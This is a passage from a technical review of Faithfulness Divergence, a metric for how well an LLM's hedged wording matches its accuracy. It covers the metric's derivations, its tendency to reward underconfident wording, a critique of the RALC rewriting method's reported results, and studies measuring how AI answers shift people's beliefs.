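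They also made two comparisons by calculation, changing one quantity at a time. With concentration fixed at 20, all four measures rose as the mean moved away from the outcome. With the mean fixed at 75% and the answer wrong, only FD rose steadily with concentration. These comparisons isolate the effect of agreement better than the four groups do, but they are still tests of the formula.

### Whether agreement means strong belief

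Treating agreement as strength of belief is the hardest part of FD to justify. If readers all agree that an answer sounds like a coin flip, their curve is narrow, even though none of them strongly expects the answer to be right or wrong. Conversely, in the example from Faraji et al., the first and third colleagues favour different candidates equally strongly. A curve fitted to both opinions would be wide, so FD would treat it as a weak belief even though both colleagues are firmly committed.

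Three hypothetical audiences show how much this matters. Each has an average perceived confidence of 50%, so its result is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

| How sure the answer sounds to readers | FD | Readers' average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 50% for nearly everyone, Beta(10.2, 10.2) | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100%, Beta(1, 1) | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 5% for half of them and 95% for the other half | 0.13 | 1.52 |

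The two measures rank the audiences in opposite orders. Whichever grade the answer gets, half the readers in the last audience thought it sounded almost certain to get the other one. FD still gives this audience the lowest score because it treats the readers as one forecaster with a very weak opinion.

A reader who learns that a claim is false should lower their probability for it from 80% to zero, not to 76%. For a belief about a single claim, the KL divergence from the new belief to the old one is exactly the Shannon surprise, and concentration doesn't affect it. The shift to 76% makes sense only if the curve represents a belief about a rate, such as how often the model is right when it uses this wording. A reader could reasonably revise such a belief gradually, but its strength should depend on how many of the model's answers the reader has already seen graded, which nine scores for one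 sentence can't measure.

There is still a case for considering how much readers agree. If everyone takes an answer to be 80% sure and it is wrong, the wording is clearly at fault. When readers interpret the answer very differently, part of the problem is ambiguity, which an evaluator may want to treat as a separate fault from overconfidence. Combining the two in one number makes them harder to separate, because a low FD could result from either well-chosen wording or wording that everyone interprets differently.

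To test whether the weight is justified, researchers could ask people how sure each answer sounds, reveal whether it is right, and then ask how surprised they are. If FD predicted those surprise ratings better than log loss calculated from the mean, the weight would have some support beyond the definition. Without such evidence, reporting that log loss and the spread of readers' scores separately requires fewer assumptions and lets an evaluator see which of the two changed.

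## What a low Faithfulness Divergence does and does not show

When readers agree closely, a model whose wording matches its accuracy exactly has an average FD of about 0.5, and it could get a better, lower score by sounding less sure than its accuracy justifies. Yeh and colleagues don't discuss this. The derivations and worked examples below are new calculations from their formula.

### The score of a perfectly calibrated model

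As readers agree more closely, FD approaches half the odds that the wording implied against the actual outcome. This limit follows from the digamma function, because ψ(x + 1) is close to ln x + 1/(2x) when x is large. For a right answer, substituting this into the formula cancels the logarithms and leaves a KL divergence of 1/(2α) − 1/(2(α + β)), and multiplying by the concentration gives (1 − *m*)/(2*m*). The same steps for a wrong answer give *m*/(2(1 − *m*)).

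Now suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right, somewhere between 0 and 1. Its expected FD is:

expected FD = *p*(1 − *m*)/(2*m*) + (1 − *p*)*m*/(2(1 − *m*))

If the wording is calibrated, *m* equals *p*. The first term becomes (1 − *p*)/2 and the second becomes *p*/2, so the total is 1/2 whatever *p* is. A model that is right 95% of the time and sounds 95% sure gets the same average score as one that guesses at random and sounds as if it is guessing.

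Wording that expresses odds of *o* = *m*/(1 − *m*) has an expected FD of *p*/(2*o*) + (1 − *p*)*o*/2. This is lowest when *o* is the square root of the true odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The minimum is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the true odds are 4 to 1, so the wording with the lowest expected FD expresses odds of 2 to 1, or about 67% confidence. Its expected FD is 0.40, compared with 0.50 for wording that sounds 80% sure.

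| True chance of being right | FD of calibrated wording | Wording with the lowest FD | Lowest FD | Log loss of calibrated wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 60% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 67% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 81% | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Log loss falls as calibrated answers become more informative, but FD doesn't.

More generally, any wording between 50% and the true probability scores below 0.5. Wording that overshoots the true probability, or falls on the wrong side of 50%, scores above 0.5. For the answer with an 80% chance, sounding 90% sure scores 0.94, but sounding 60% sure scores only 0.42. An average FD well above 0.5 is therefore a fairly good sign of overconfidence. An evaluator might want this asymmetry where overconfidence does more harm than excessive caution, as it could in medical advice. But a score below 0.5 is a sign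 of extra caution or of disagreement among readers, not of better calibration.

Measures of confidence can have nearly the same FD but differ in how well they identify wrong answers. Yeh and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a standard correction that adjusts confidence to fit observed accuracy, to three measures: the average probability the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer, the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed in meaning, and perceived confidence. After the correction, their average FDs were 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49 respectively. Before the correction, agreement between samples had an average AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, of 0.65 across the three question sets, compared with 0.55 for perceived confidence. Platt scaling usually leaves the order of answers unchanged, so these AUROCs should usually stay the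 same after it. Agreement also had the lowest calibration error after the correction, 0.06 compared with 0.11 for perceived confidence.

The 1/2 benchmark is an approximation that requires both α and β to be large. With a concentration of 20.3, calibrated wording at 80% has an expected FD of 0.48, and wording at 67% would still do better, at 0.39. With a concentration of 2, the calibrated score falls to 0.33. The approximation is also inaccurate at extreme means, even when readers agree fairly closely. At a mean of 99% and a concentration of 20.3, β is only 0.2, so a wrong answer scores 26 instead of the 49.5 that the limit gives, and calibrated wording has an expected FD of 0.27. At ordinary concentrations, calibrated wording therefore scores somewhat better when it is close to certain, but almost the same at 80% as at 50%.

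### How ambiguity lowers the score

An answer can also get a low FD because readers disagree about how confident it sounds. As the concentration approaches zero, the KL divergence approaches log loss, which is finite, but the weight on the divergence approaches zero. FD therefore approaches zero whether the answer is right or wrong.

Fairly ordinary scores can give a wrong answer a low FD, even when most of them are close to 100. Suppose seven of an answer's nine scores are 95 and the other two are 5. The mean is 75% and the concentration is 0.19. If the answer is wrong, its FD is 0.23. A right answer whose nine scores are all 60 has a higher FD, about 0.33.

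The fallback rules can make FD change sharply when the scores hardly change. If the seven scores were 100 and the other two were 0, the concentration would jump to the fallback value of 9, and FD for a wrong answer would be 1.58, about seven times as high.

The four groups of answers that Yeh and colleagues used to test FD show some sign of the problem. The wrong answers with high confidence and low agreement had an average FD of 0.49, about what a perfectly calibrated model would average over all its answers, right and wrong. Someone who saw only that score could not tell that every answer in the group was wrong.

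### Scores that depend on a numerical floor

If all nine scores are 100, FD for a wrong answer depends on a technical setting, the floor on β. Without a floor, FD would be infinite. The floor of one millionth gives the curve Beta(9, 0.000001) and an FD of about 119, while a floor of 0.001 would give about 57. Each tenfold reduction in the floor adds about 21 to FD, and neither the wording nor its readers determine which floor is right.

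Lowering a single score from 100 to 99 avoids the floor, but the formula then fits a concentration of 99. FD for a wrong answer rises from 119 to 177, even though the answer sounds slightly less certain.

A few answers like these can dominate an average. Yeh and colleagues report a mean FD of 68.9 for the uncorrected probabilities that models gave to their own tokens, with a standard deviation of 96.5 across models and question sets. They don't explain the figure, but extreme fits are the likely cause. A wrong answer whose 20 samples all had a token probability of 1 would score about 264, so the average could reach 68.9 if only about a quarter of the answers scored that much. The floor may not account for the whole figure, since probabilities clustered tightly around 99.9% can also give scores in the hundreds. Either way, the fall from 68.9 to 0.50 after Platt scaling mostly shows that the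 correction moved answers away from certainty.

The result for agreement between samples is harder to explain. Here α is the number of samples in the largest group with the same meaning, and β is the number of remaining samples, with the same floor. A unanimous wrong answer should again score about 264. The reported mean is only 2.1, which is possible only if fewer than 1% of answers were both unanimous and wrong. That seems unlikely, because the models got 28% to 51% of questions wrong, depending on the question set, and Yeh and colleagues say a substantial proportion of answers were unanimous. Perhaps the code used a different floor or left some answers out.

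The floor seems to matter much less for perceived confidence. With a mean FD of 1.49, at most about 1% of answers can be wrong and have nine scores of 100. An evaluator can check the floor's effect by recalculating FD with several floors and reporting the median as well as the mean.

### What the authors claim for FD

Yeh and colleagues partly answer these objections by describing FD as a diagnostic tool, "not as a proper scoring rule or a training objective". This is reasonable, since a measure can help to find badly worded answers even if minimising it would produce excessive hedging.

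However, they also use Faithfulness Divergence (FD) to choose between methods. They adopted Platt scaling over three alternatives because it had the lowest error in five of six comparisons, three of which used FD. When choosing how many hedges to offer the model that rewrites answers, they looked partly for the lowest FD. Picking the option with the lowest FD is a kind of optimisation, even though no model is trained on FD.

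Their claim that FD measures how far a response's confidence is from the model's actual uncertainty is harder to defend, because the formula contains only α, β and the grade. Suppose two models give the same wrong answer in the same words, which convey 80% confidence with a concentration of 20.3. One model repeats the answer in 95% of its samples and the other in only 40%. Both responses have an FD of 1.90, even though the wording understates the first model's confidence and overstates the second's under Yona and colleagues' definition of intrinsic confidence.

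If a model's own confidence always matched its accuracy, the two standards would agree and FD might serve as a stand-in for a measure of faithfulness. Even then, because of the square-root result, wording closer to 50% than the model's actual confidence would get the lowest score. When Yeh and colleagues calculate FD from agreement between samples instead of wording, the formula includes the model's own confidence, but only as the quantity tested against the truth.

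### Why a single grade can't test the spread

A different formula might fix the square-root problem, since log loss and the Brier score reward stating the true probability. The way FD uses the spread of the curve is much harder to fix.

The readers' curve is a second-order distribution, meaning that it assigns probabilities to probabilities. In machine learning, such curves usually represent a model's uncertainty about the right probability to give. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any score could give a forecaster a reason to report this uncertainty honestly, as proper scoring rules do for ordinary probabilities, and concluded that there seems to be no such score.

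Suppose two forecasters' beliefs about the probability that an answer is right are Beta(7, 3) and Beta(1.4, 0.6). The first forecaster is much more certain of that probability, but both curves have a mean of 70%. Whatever curve a forecaster reports, the expected score is 0.7 times its score if the answer is right plus 0.3 times its score if the answer is wrong. The width of the forecaster's own belief doesn't affect this result. Any report that is best for the first forecaster is therefore also best for the second, so no score can make each of them do strictly best by reporting their own curve.

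The formal theorem covers two kinds of score. The first always improves when the reported curve gives the actual outcome a higher mean probability. The second sometimes improves when that probability is lower, and must also meet a technical condition. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that these cases don't quite cover every possible score. The theorem also seems too broadly stated in the first case. It rules out even weakly proper scores, for which honesty does at least as well as any other report, but the Brier score of the curve's mean appears to be a counterexample. The simple argument doesn't depend on that case, because the Brier score still gives no reason to report the right spread.

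Bengs and colleagues say the difficulty arises because the prediction is a distribution over probabilities, but the evidence is a single outcome. To test the prediction directly, an evaluator would need to observe the probabilities themselves.

In a follow-up, *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) argue that a second-order method needs a reference distribution as its target. They find that the popular methods they study don't match one, so the methods' uncertainty values are useful for ranking cases but have no reliable absolute meaning.

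FD's curve is meant to describe how readers interpret a sentence, so readers can supply the reference distribution that is missing for a forecaster's belief. Yeh and colleagues leave the concentration unchanged when they correct confidence because they see no theoretical target for it, but the variation in people's scores for the sentence provides an empirical one. The impossibility result becomes a problem only when FD uses that variation as the strength of a belief and scores it against a single grade.

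### Proposals from 2026

Researchers have since looked for other ways to test second-order predictions. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* says there is still no broadly accepted method.

One approach is to collect more than one outcome for each case. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with drawings that can look like either a vase or two faces. In one set, every drawing is ambiguous and people split evenly. The other set mixes clear vases with clear faces that a classifier hasn't learned to tell apart. The classifier should give every drawing in both sets a 50% chance of being labelled a vase, and one label per drawing isn't enough to distinguish the sets. With two independent labels per drawing, the labels agree half the time in the first set and always in the second. The paper uses such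 pairs to measure the error in a model's stated spread, and to correct the spread along with the mean.

The need for repeated labels is also the main limitation acknowledged in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024), which introduced the underlying idea. The limitation is severe for factual answers, because a second careful grading of "The film came out in 1994" will give the same result as the first and so add no information. Applied literally, the method would require the widest possible curve, with all its weight at 0% and 100%. That curve has a concentration of zero, so its FD would be zero. An evaluator could instead grade two fresh answers to the same question, but this would test how reliably the model answers, not how readers interpret one sentence.

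*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test that needs only one grade per case. A model is "epistemically calibrated" if, among all cases where it gives the same curve, the share of positive outcomes equals the curve's mean. Hoarau proves that the spread of such a model's curves adds no information about the outcome beyond what the mean provides.

This check would be useful if it were adapted to wording. An evaluator could take the answers with a perceived confidence of about 80% and compare the accuracy of those on which readers agree with that of the rest. If accuracy were 85% where readers agree and 60% elsewhere, perceived confidence alone would be misleading for both groups. But the test can't show whether the spread is the right size, because widening every curve without changing its mean would leave an epistemically calibrated model calibrated, as long as the same answers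 stayed grouped together.

Which test to use also depends on the purpose. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, using images that many people had labelled. They measured how well each method found regret, the part of the model's error that a perfect predictor would avoid, and how well it did on more common tasks, such as spotting unfamiliar images. Some methods ranked first on one task and last on another, so Paplhám and colleagues argue that researchers should state which decision an uncertainty estimate is meant to support.

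A reader's decision whether to trust an answer usually depends on a single probability. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes the same point about decisions in general, since the action with the best expected result depends on one overall distribution even when the model's belief is more elaborate. This is another reason to score the mean separately from the spread.

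### What to report beside FD

The next table shows why no single measure is enough. Five hypothetical models each answer the same 20 questions and get 14 right. The first two express 50% confidence in ten answers, five of which are right, and higher confidence in the other ten, nine of which are right. The FD values assume that readers agree closely.

| Perceived confidence | FD | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
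|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 75% or 50% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Always 70% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Always 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Always 90% | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

FD gives the same score to the most informative calibrated model and to one that expresses 50% confidence in every answer. It gives a better score to the second model, which is too cautious. The best reason to keep FD in the report is that it clearly separates the last two models, which have the same ECE and Brier score, because only one of them is overconfident.

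Evaluations should report Faithfulness Divergence alongside ECE, AUROC and a proper score such as the Brier score or log loss. The proper score is the best single basis for ranking systems because it rewards both calibration and sharpness, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains. Sharpness means making predictions as definite as the evidence allows.

The report should also give the median and range of concentration across answers, and the share of answers that relied on a fallback rule or the floor. If a new method lowers both FD and concentration, the wording may simply have become more ambiguous.

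A method's Faithfulness Divergence (FD) can be compared with that of a baseline that uses the same wording for every answer. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the models that Yeh and colleagues tested were right 72% of the time on average. Making every answer sound 72% sure would give an FD of about 0.50, and making them all sound 62% sure would lower it to 0.45. A reader couldn't use either wording to tell which answers to doubt, so an FD of 0.5 isn't enough to show that a method hedges on the right answers.

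## Testing a method that rewrites answers to fit their accuracy

Yeh and colleagues introduced FD and a method for lowering it, Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration (RALC). RALC estimates how likely an answer is to be right, then rewrites it with hedges that convey roughly that probability. They report FD, calibration error and AUROC for the same answers, so readers can judge how much a large improvement in one measure means by checking the other two.

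The experiment covered five open models: the three that also stand in for readers, plus GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B-IT. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice exams), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

### From twenty samples to a rewritten sentence

For each question, the model answers 20 times and another language model groups the answers by meaning. RALC keeps the first answer from the largest group. In a hypothetical case, this answer is "The film came out in 1994", and 16 of the 20 answers agree with it.

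RALC can estimate confidence from any of three signals. The first is agreement among the samples, which here gives Beta(16, 4), a curve with a mean of 80% and a concentration of 20. The second is the average probability the model gave to the tokens in each agreeing sample. The third is the answer's wording, as scored by the three-model ensemble.

Platt scaling then corrects the mean to fit observed accuracy. It raises the odds to a power and multiplies the result by a constant, choosing the two numbers that give the lowest log loss on a set of graded answers. Yeh and colleagues fit these numbers on the first 30% of each question set and test on the remaining 70%. If the power is 0.5 and the constant is 0.75, odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1 and then 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The concentration stays at 20, so the corrected curve is Beta(12, 8).

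RALC then looks for hedges that readers would interpret in a similar way. To build its list of hedges, Yeh and colleagues collected them from language models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-OSS-20B added each hedge to 20 sentences that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home." The ensemble scored each sentence nine times, which gave up to 180 scores per hedge, and a single curve was fitted to them.

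From this list, RALC takes the 30 hedges whose means are closest to the target's, then keeps the five whose curves have the smallest Wasserstein distance from the target curve. This distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one curve into the other. A hedge with a mean of 62% and a standard deviation of 12 points is only about 2 points from Beta(12, 8). One with a mean of exactly 60% but a standard deviation of 25 points is about 13 points away, because readers disagree about it much more.

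Given the answer and the five hedges, GPT-OSS-20B might write "The film probably came out in 1994." Finally, the ensemble scores the new sentence. Suppose the original sounds 90% sure and the new version 60%, both with a concentration of 20. FD falls from 4.10 to 0.73 if the answer is wrong but rises from 0.05 to 0.33 if it is right. If 60% of such answers are right, average FD falls from 1.67 to 0.49.

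Using agreement among samples has two technical problems. First, the concentration of 20 is just the number of samples, but RALC matches it to how closely readers agree about a hedge. An evaluator who drew 100 samples would get hedges with narrower curves, even though nothing about the readers had changed.

Second, unanimous answers have extreme odds. The odds are 19 to 1 when 19 of 20 samples agree, but 20 million to 1 when all 20 agree, because of the floor of one millionth. If unanimous answers are right only 65% of the time, Platt scaling needs a power close to zero to bring those odds down, which flattens the differences among all the other answers. With a power of 0.05 and a constant of 0.8, unanimous answers get a confidence of 65%, while answers with 11 to 19 agreeing samples all get between 45% and 48%. This follows from the published formulas, although the code may handle such cases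 differently.

### Calibration error when readers disagree

Ordinary ECE puts each answer in a single confidence group, which isn't possible when the answer's confidence is a distribution of probabilities. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) generalises ECE by dividing each answer among all the groups. This version was designed partly to evaluate radiologists, who write phrases like "likely pneumonia" instead of giving a probability.

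They give Beta(2, 2) as a possible curve for "maybe". If the confidence scale is split into five equal groups, about 10% of a "maybe" answer belongs to the lowest group (0% to 20%), 25% to the next, 30% to the middle one, and 25% and 10% to the top two. These shares weight each answer's contribution to a group's accuracy and average confidence. The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary ECE, and the two measures are equal if all readers take a given phrase to mean the same number.

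Disagreement among readers can raise generalised ECE even when average confidence exactly matches accuracy. If a model's answers all contain "maybe" and half of them are right, its ordinary ECE is zero, but its generalised ECE is about 0.19 because many readers take "maybe" to mean a probability well above or below 50%.

FD moves in the opposite direction from generalised ECE. For wording with a mean of 80% and answers that are right 80% of the time, raising the concentration from 2 to 20 lowers generalised ECE from 0.19 to 0.07 but raises average FD from 0.33 to 0.48. An evaluator using only one measure could therefore conclude that clearer wording had made the answers better or worse, depending on the measure.

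### Large reductions in error, small gains in discrimination

When RALC was fitted and tested on the same question set, it lowered average FD by up to 66% and generalised ECE by up to 58%, in both cases using agreement among samples. Yeh and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, asking the model to hedge when uncertain.

The next table averages their results over the five models and three question sets. The last row is a new calculation for a hypothetical method that gives every answer in a question set the same hedge, with a mean equal to the average accuracy on that set and a concentration of 20.

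| Answers | FD | Generalised ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.54 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Model asked to hedge | 1.47 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| RALC, from wording | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| RALC, from token probability | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| RALC, from agreement among samples | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Same hedge on every answer | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Asking for hedges did little to reduce either error. It lowered FD by 11% on MMLU but only 4% on TruthfulQA and 2% on SQuAD 2.0. RALC also did better than a version that gave the rewriting model the target curve's parameters but no suggested hedges, so the hedge list seems to help.

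When RALC started from the original wording, it did not change the average AUROC, which remained lower than when the model was just asked to hedge. On SQuAD 2.0, this version cut FD by 62% and generalised ECE by 43%, but its AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. The original answers had sounded 84% sure on average but were right only 56% of the time, so making all of them sound less sure was enough to produce those reductions.

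Platt scaling makes this outcome likely when a signal is uninformative, because the best power is close to zero and every answer gets nearly the same confidence, roughly equal to average accuracy. This also explains why all three signals had an FD of 0.49 to 0.51 after Platt scaling, close to the 0.5 benchmark for calibrated wording.

Agreement among samples does add some information. With that signal, rewriting raised AUROC from 0.51 to 0.64 on MMLU, from 0.50 to 0.59 on SQuAD 2.0 and from 0.61 to 0.66 on TruthfulQA. The gains are real but modest, and much smaller than you would expect from a 66% fall in FD.

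The constant hedge has the best FD and generalised ECE in the table, although it doesn't help readers tell which answers to doubt. Its advantage depends partly on how closely readers agree about what the hedge means. If they agreed less, with a concentration of 10 instead of 20, its generalised ECE would be about 0.12, still lower than RALC's best average of 0.15.

Wang and colleagues report Brier scores, which reward discrimination as well as calibration. When GPT-4o described its confidence on TruthfulQA with set phrases, Platt scaling lowered its Brier score from 0.28 to 0.20. If it had instead stated its average accuracy, 35%, for every answer, it would have scored 0.23, so more than half of the improvement was possible without distinguishing one answer from another. Yeh and colleagues don't report Brier scores for the rewritten answers, so readers can't make the same comparison for RALC.

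The published figures for agreement among samples are also inconsistent. The table of per-model results implies FD reductions of 44% on MMLU and 74% on each of the other two sets, but the figures in the summary are 22%, 66% and 66%. The table and summary do match for wording and token probability. This report uses the summary figures.

### Better calibration with worse FD

For GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU, rewriting from the wording signal lowered generalised ECE from 0.152 to 0.128 but nearly doubled FD, from 0.579 to 1.118. Rewriting from token probability instead lowered generalised ECE to 0.138 and raised FD to 1.333. Generalised ECE also fell while FD rose for Gemma-4-31B-IT with the wording signal, although FD rose only slightly, from 1.047 to 1.077. Both measures improved in the other 42 combinations of model, question set and signal.

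The two measures can disagree when a correction replaces underconfidence with a smaller amount of overconfidence. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and sounds 80% sure. If rewriting makes it sound 95% sure, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 10 points to 5. But when readers agree closely, average FD rises from 0.31 to 0.97 because it penalises the few confident mistakes heavily. The Brier score and log loss agree with calibration in this example, as both improve slightly.

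Greater agreement among readers could also have contributed, since it lowers generalised ECE and raises FD. The MMLU prompt told models to return only the letter of their answer, and a full sentence with a familiar hedge may be easier to judge for confidence than "B" alone. But agreement alone can't raise the FD of calibrated wording far above 0.5, so an FD of 1.118 means at least some of the new sentences sounded too sure.

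This rewrite would be acceptable if judged on generalised ECE alone, but not on FD alone. Simply asking GPT-OSS-20B to hedge gave an FD of 0.530 on MMLU, lower than any version of RALC achieved. Yeh and colleagues attribute such exceptions to the signals of particular models but don't examine this one. Publishing the average perceived confidence before and after rewriting, along with the model's accuracy, would show whether the correction had overshot.

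### Using a correction on different questions

Platt scaling needs graded answers, which may not exist for the questions people ask. Yeh and colleagues therefore fitted the correction on each question set and tested it on the other two. Average FD and generalised ECE improved in every case, and agreement among samples was the most reliable signal overall.

Corrections transferred well between SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, where the models were overconfident by similar amounts. When agreement among samples was the measure of confidence, a correction fitted on TruthfulQA lowered FD on SQuAD 2.0 by 66%, as much as one fitted on SQuAD 2.0 itself. A correction fitted on MMLU lowered it by only 36%.

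Surprisingly, MMLU's own correction lowered its FD by only 22%, while the corrections learned from SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA lowered it by 44% and 60%. Yeh and colleagues suggest that a question set with little overconfidence gives Platt scaling too little to learn from. This is plausible for the wording signal, which exceeded accuracy on MMLU by only 5 points, but less convincing for agreement among samples, which exceeded it by 18 points.

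Another possible explanation is that cautious answers get better FD scores. A correction learned from more overconfident answers will tend to make MMLU answers sound less sure than they should, which improves their FD. The published reductions imply that FD on MMLU ended at about 0.73 with the correction learned from MMLU, 0.47 with the one from SQuAD 2.0 and 0.43 with the one from TruthfulQA. The last two are below the 0.5 expected of calibrated wording.

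On MMLU, the correction borrowed from TruthfulQA also reduced generalised ECE by a larger percentage than MMLU's own (62% against 50%), but MMLU's own left the smaller error (about 0.10 against about 0.12). The percentages aren't directly comparable because dividing the absolute reductions by them gives starting errors of 0.33 for the borrowed correction and 0.21 for MMLU's own, even though both tests should have begun with the same answers.

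### What a replication should check

The most important missing evidence is how people interpret the rewritten answers. Researchers could have one group score the originals and another score the new versions, without giving either group examples of what particular hedges should score. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes a test that reuses existing ratings. People had already rated explanations written with low, medium or high confidence. The researchers kept only the ratings for explanations whose style fitted the model's own confidence, to simulate a model that matched its wording to its confidence.

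Any new readers, human or model, should not have helped build the hedge list. In RALC, the same three models score the hedges, the original answers and the rewritten answers. Yeh and colleagues report a correlation above 0.9 between the corrected confidence and how sure the new wording sounds, but this partly reflects how consistently the models score the same hedges. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* avoids some of this circularity by sorting hedges by their average human ratings.

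A constant-hedge baseline would take little extra work. Researchers could calculate average accuracy on the 30% of answers used for Platt scaling, choose one hedge that conveys it, and add that hedge to every test answer. RALC should have to beat this baseline on the Brier score or log loss as well as on AUROC. Wang and colleagues warn of a similar problem in medicine, where replacing every "present" with "maybe" in radiologists' reports would make them much less informative.

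The rewritten answers also need to make the same claims as the originals. Yeh and colleagues checked this with a model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. Their score gives half credit when one sentence neither follows from the other nor contradicts it, so a vague rewrite could still score fairly well. People should check a sample of the rewrites, especially where the target confidence is low, because the hedge list includes phrases such as "I have no idea" that could turn an answer into a refusal.

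Hedging can affect the grades a language model gives, so researchers should be careful about using one to grade the rewritten answers. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed different versions of the same 504 papers and consistently gave lower scores to versions with more hedging. Reviewing a paper is more subjective than checking a fact, and Yeh and colleagues told their grader to ignore hedges. Even so, people should grade some of the answers, especially because GPT-OSS-20B was the grader, the rewriter and one of the models under test.

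Fitting Platt scaling on the first 30% of a question set could be a problem if the file is sorted by subject, because the questions left for testing would cover different subjects. Shuffling the questions before splitting them would avoid this, and repeating the shuffle and split several times would show how much the results vary.

Finally, the comparison with asking for hedges should include current frontier models, because the effect of asking varies so much between models. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao and colleagues tried a similar prompt on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.50 to 0.66 for GPT-OSS-20B, but only from 0.50 to 0.53 for GPT-5. They counted refusals as zero confidence and used a different scorer, so these figures aren't directly comparable with RALC's. But if a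 newer model responds to the prompt as well as Claude Sonnet 4 did, drawing 20 samples and rewriting every answer may not be worth the extra computation.

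## Measuring whether an answer moves people toward the truth

A person's belief after reading an answer depends on how sure the answer sounds, what the person believed beforehand, and how far they trust the source. Rewriting an answer so that its perceived confidence matches its accuracy could therefore leave people no better informed. The direct test is to ask people for a probability before and after they read the answer, then score both against the truth.

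### What perceived confidence leaves out

In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, one group read the AI system's messages without seeing the puzzle board. They rated how confident it sounded at 86 out of 100 and gave it a 78% chance of having picked the right piece. Another group read the same messages but could also see the board. They rated its confidence at 83 but gave it only a 54% chance of being right.

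Hedges also changed the two ratings by different amounts. When the researchers added hedges to moves they knew were wrong, apparent confidence fell by 50 points, but the estimated chance of being right fell by only 17. An evaluator who treated apparent confidence as belief would have overestimated those hedges' effect on belief by a factor of about three.

How far an answer moves people also depends on what they believed beforehand. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people how likely it was that the person in a photograph was over 21, showed them an AI system's verdict, and let them revise their answers. When the verdict was "More likely Over 21", the average estimate rose from 2.5% to 32% among people who had started at 10% or below. It rose by only about 8 points among those who had started between 40% and 50%, and barely changed among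 those at 90% or above.

Trust in the AI alone can't explain this pattern. The system gave that verdict for 83% of the people who were over 21 and about 30% of those who weren't. If its mistakes were unrelated to the participants' own, Bayes' rule would raise a belief of 2.5% to about 7% and a belief of 45% to about 69%. Participants who started at 2.5% moved much too far, while those who started at 45% didn't move nearly far enough. Perhaps those who reported 2.5% were less sure than they claimed.

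A person's trust in a system can also carry over from unrelated tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its answers were right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively. Each 10-point increase in people's estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task went with a 3 to 4 point increase in their estimate at the start of the next.

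Biswas and colleagues also measured how firmly people held these beliefs. Before each task, they asked people how accurate they would think the assistant was if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 60% and expects to move to 64% after a right answer or 54% after a wrong one has a belief with a concentration of 9, because (0.6 × 9 + 1)/10 is 0.64. This measures the strength of a belief more directly than the agreement among readers that FD uses. People's beliefs still moved only about half as far as the calculation predicted.

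### Asking before and after

The procedure has five steps:

1. Show a person a claim and ask how likely it is to be true.
2. Show them the model's answer.
3. Ask for the probability again.
4. Check the claim against an answer key.
5. Score both probabilities with the same proper scoring rule and calculate the improvement.

The claim in the first step shouldn't give away the model's answer, so Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, chose the claims independently and had the model answer a related question. For a claim about where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, for example, they asked the model, "What was the location of the Summer Olympics in 2016?"

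People need a reason to report both probabilities honestly. If only the second affects their pay, they have little reason to think about the first. Kovach and colleagues randomly picked one round for each person, then one of the two reports from that round with equal probability. The report's accuracy determined the person's chance of winning a fixed $6 bonus. Paying in chances of a prize, known as a binarized scoring rule, gives people who dislike risk no reason to shade their reports toward 50%.

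Explaining such a rule in detail can make people's reports less truthful, as happened in an earlier experiment that Kovach and colleagues cite. They therefore told participants only that honest reports would give them the best chance of the bonus, and offered the details afterwards.

Wu and colleagues instead paid a bonus for accuracy on factual claims. Elsewhere they count a belief as accurate if it is on the correct side of 50%. If the bonus used the same rule, people had no reason to distinguish 60% from 95%. The slider also didn't allow an answer of 50%, so people with no idea had to lean one way. That is reasonable for studying changes of opinion, but a study of calibration should let people say they don't know.

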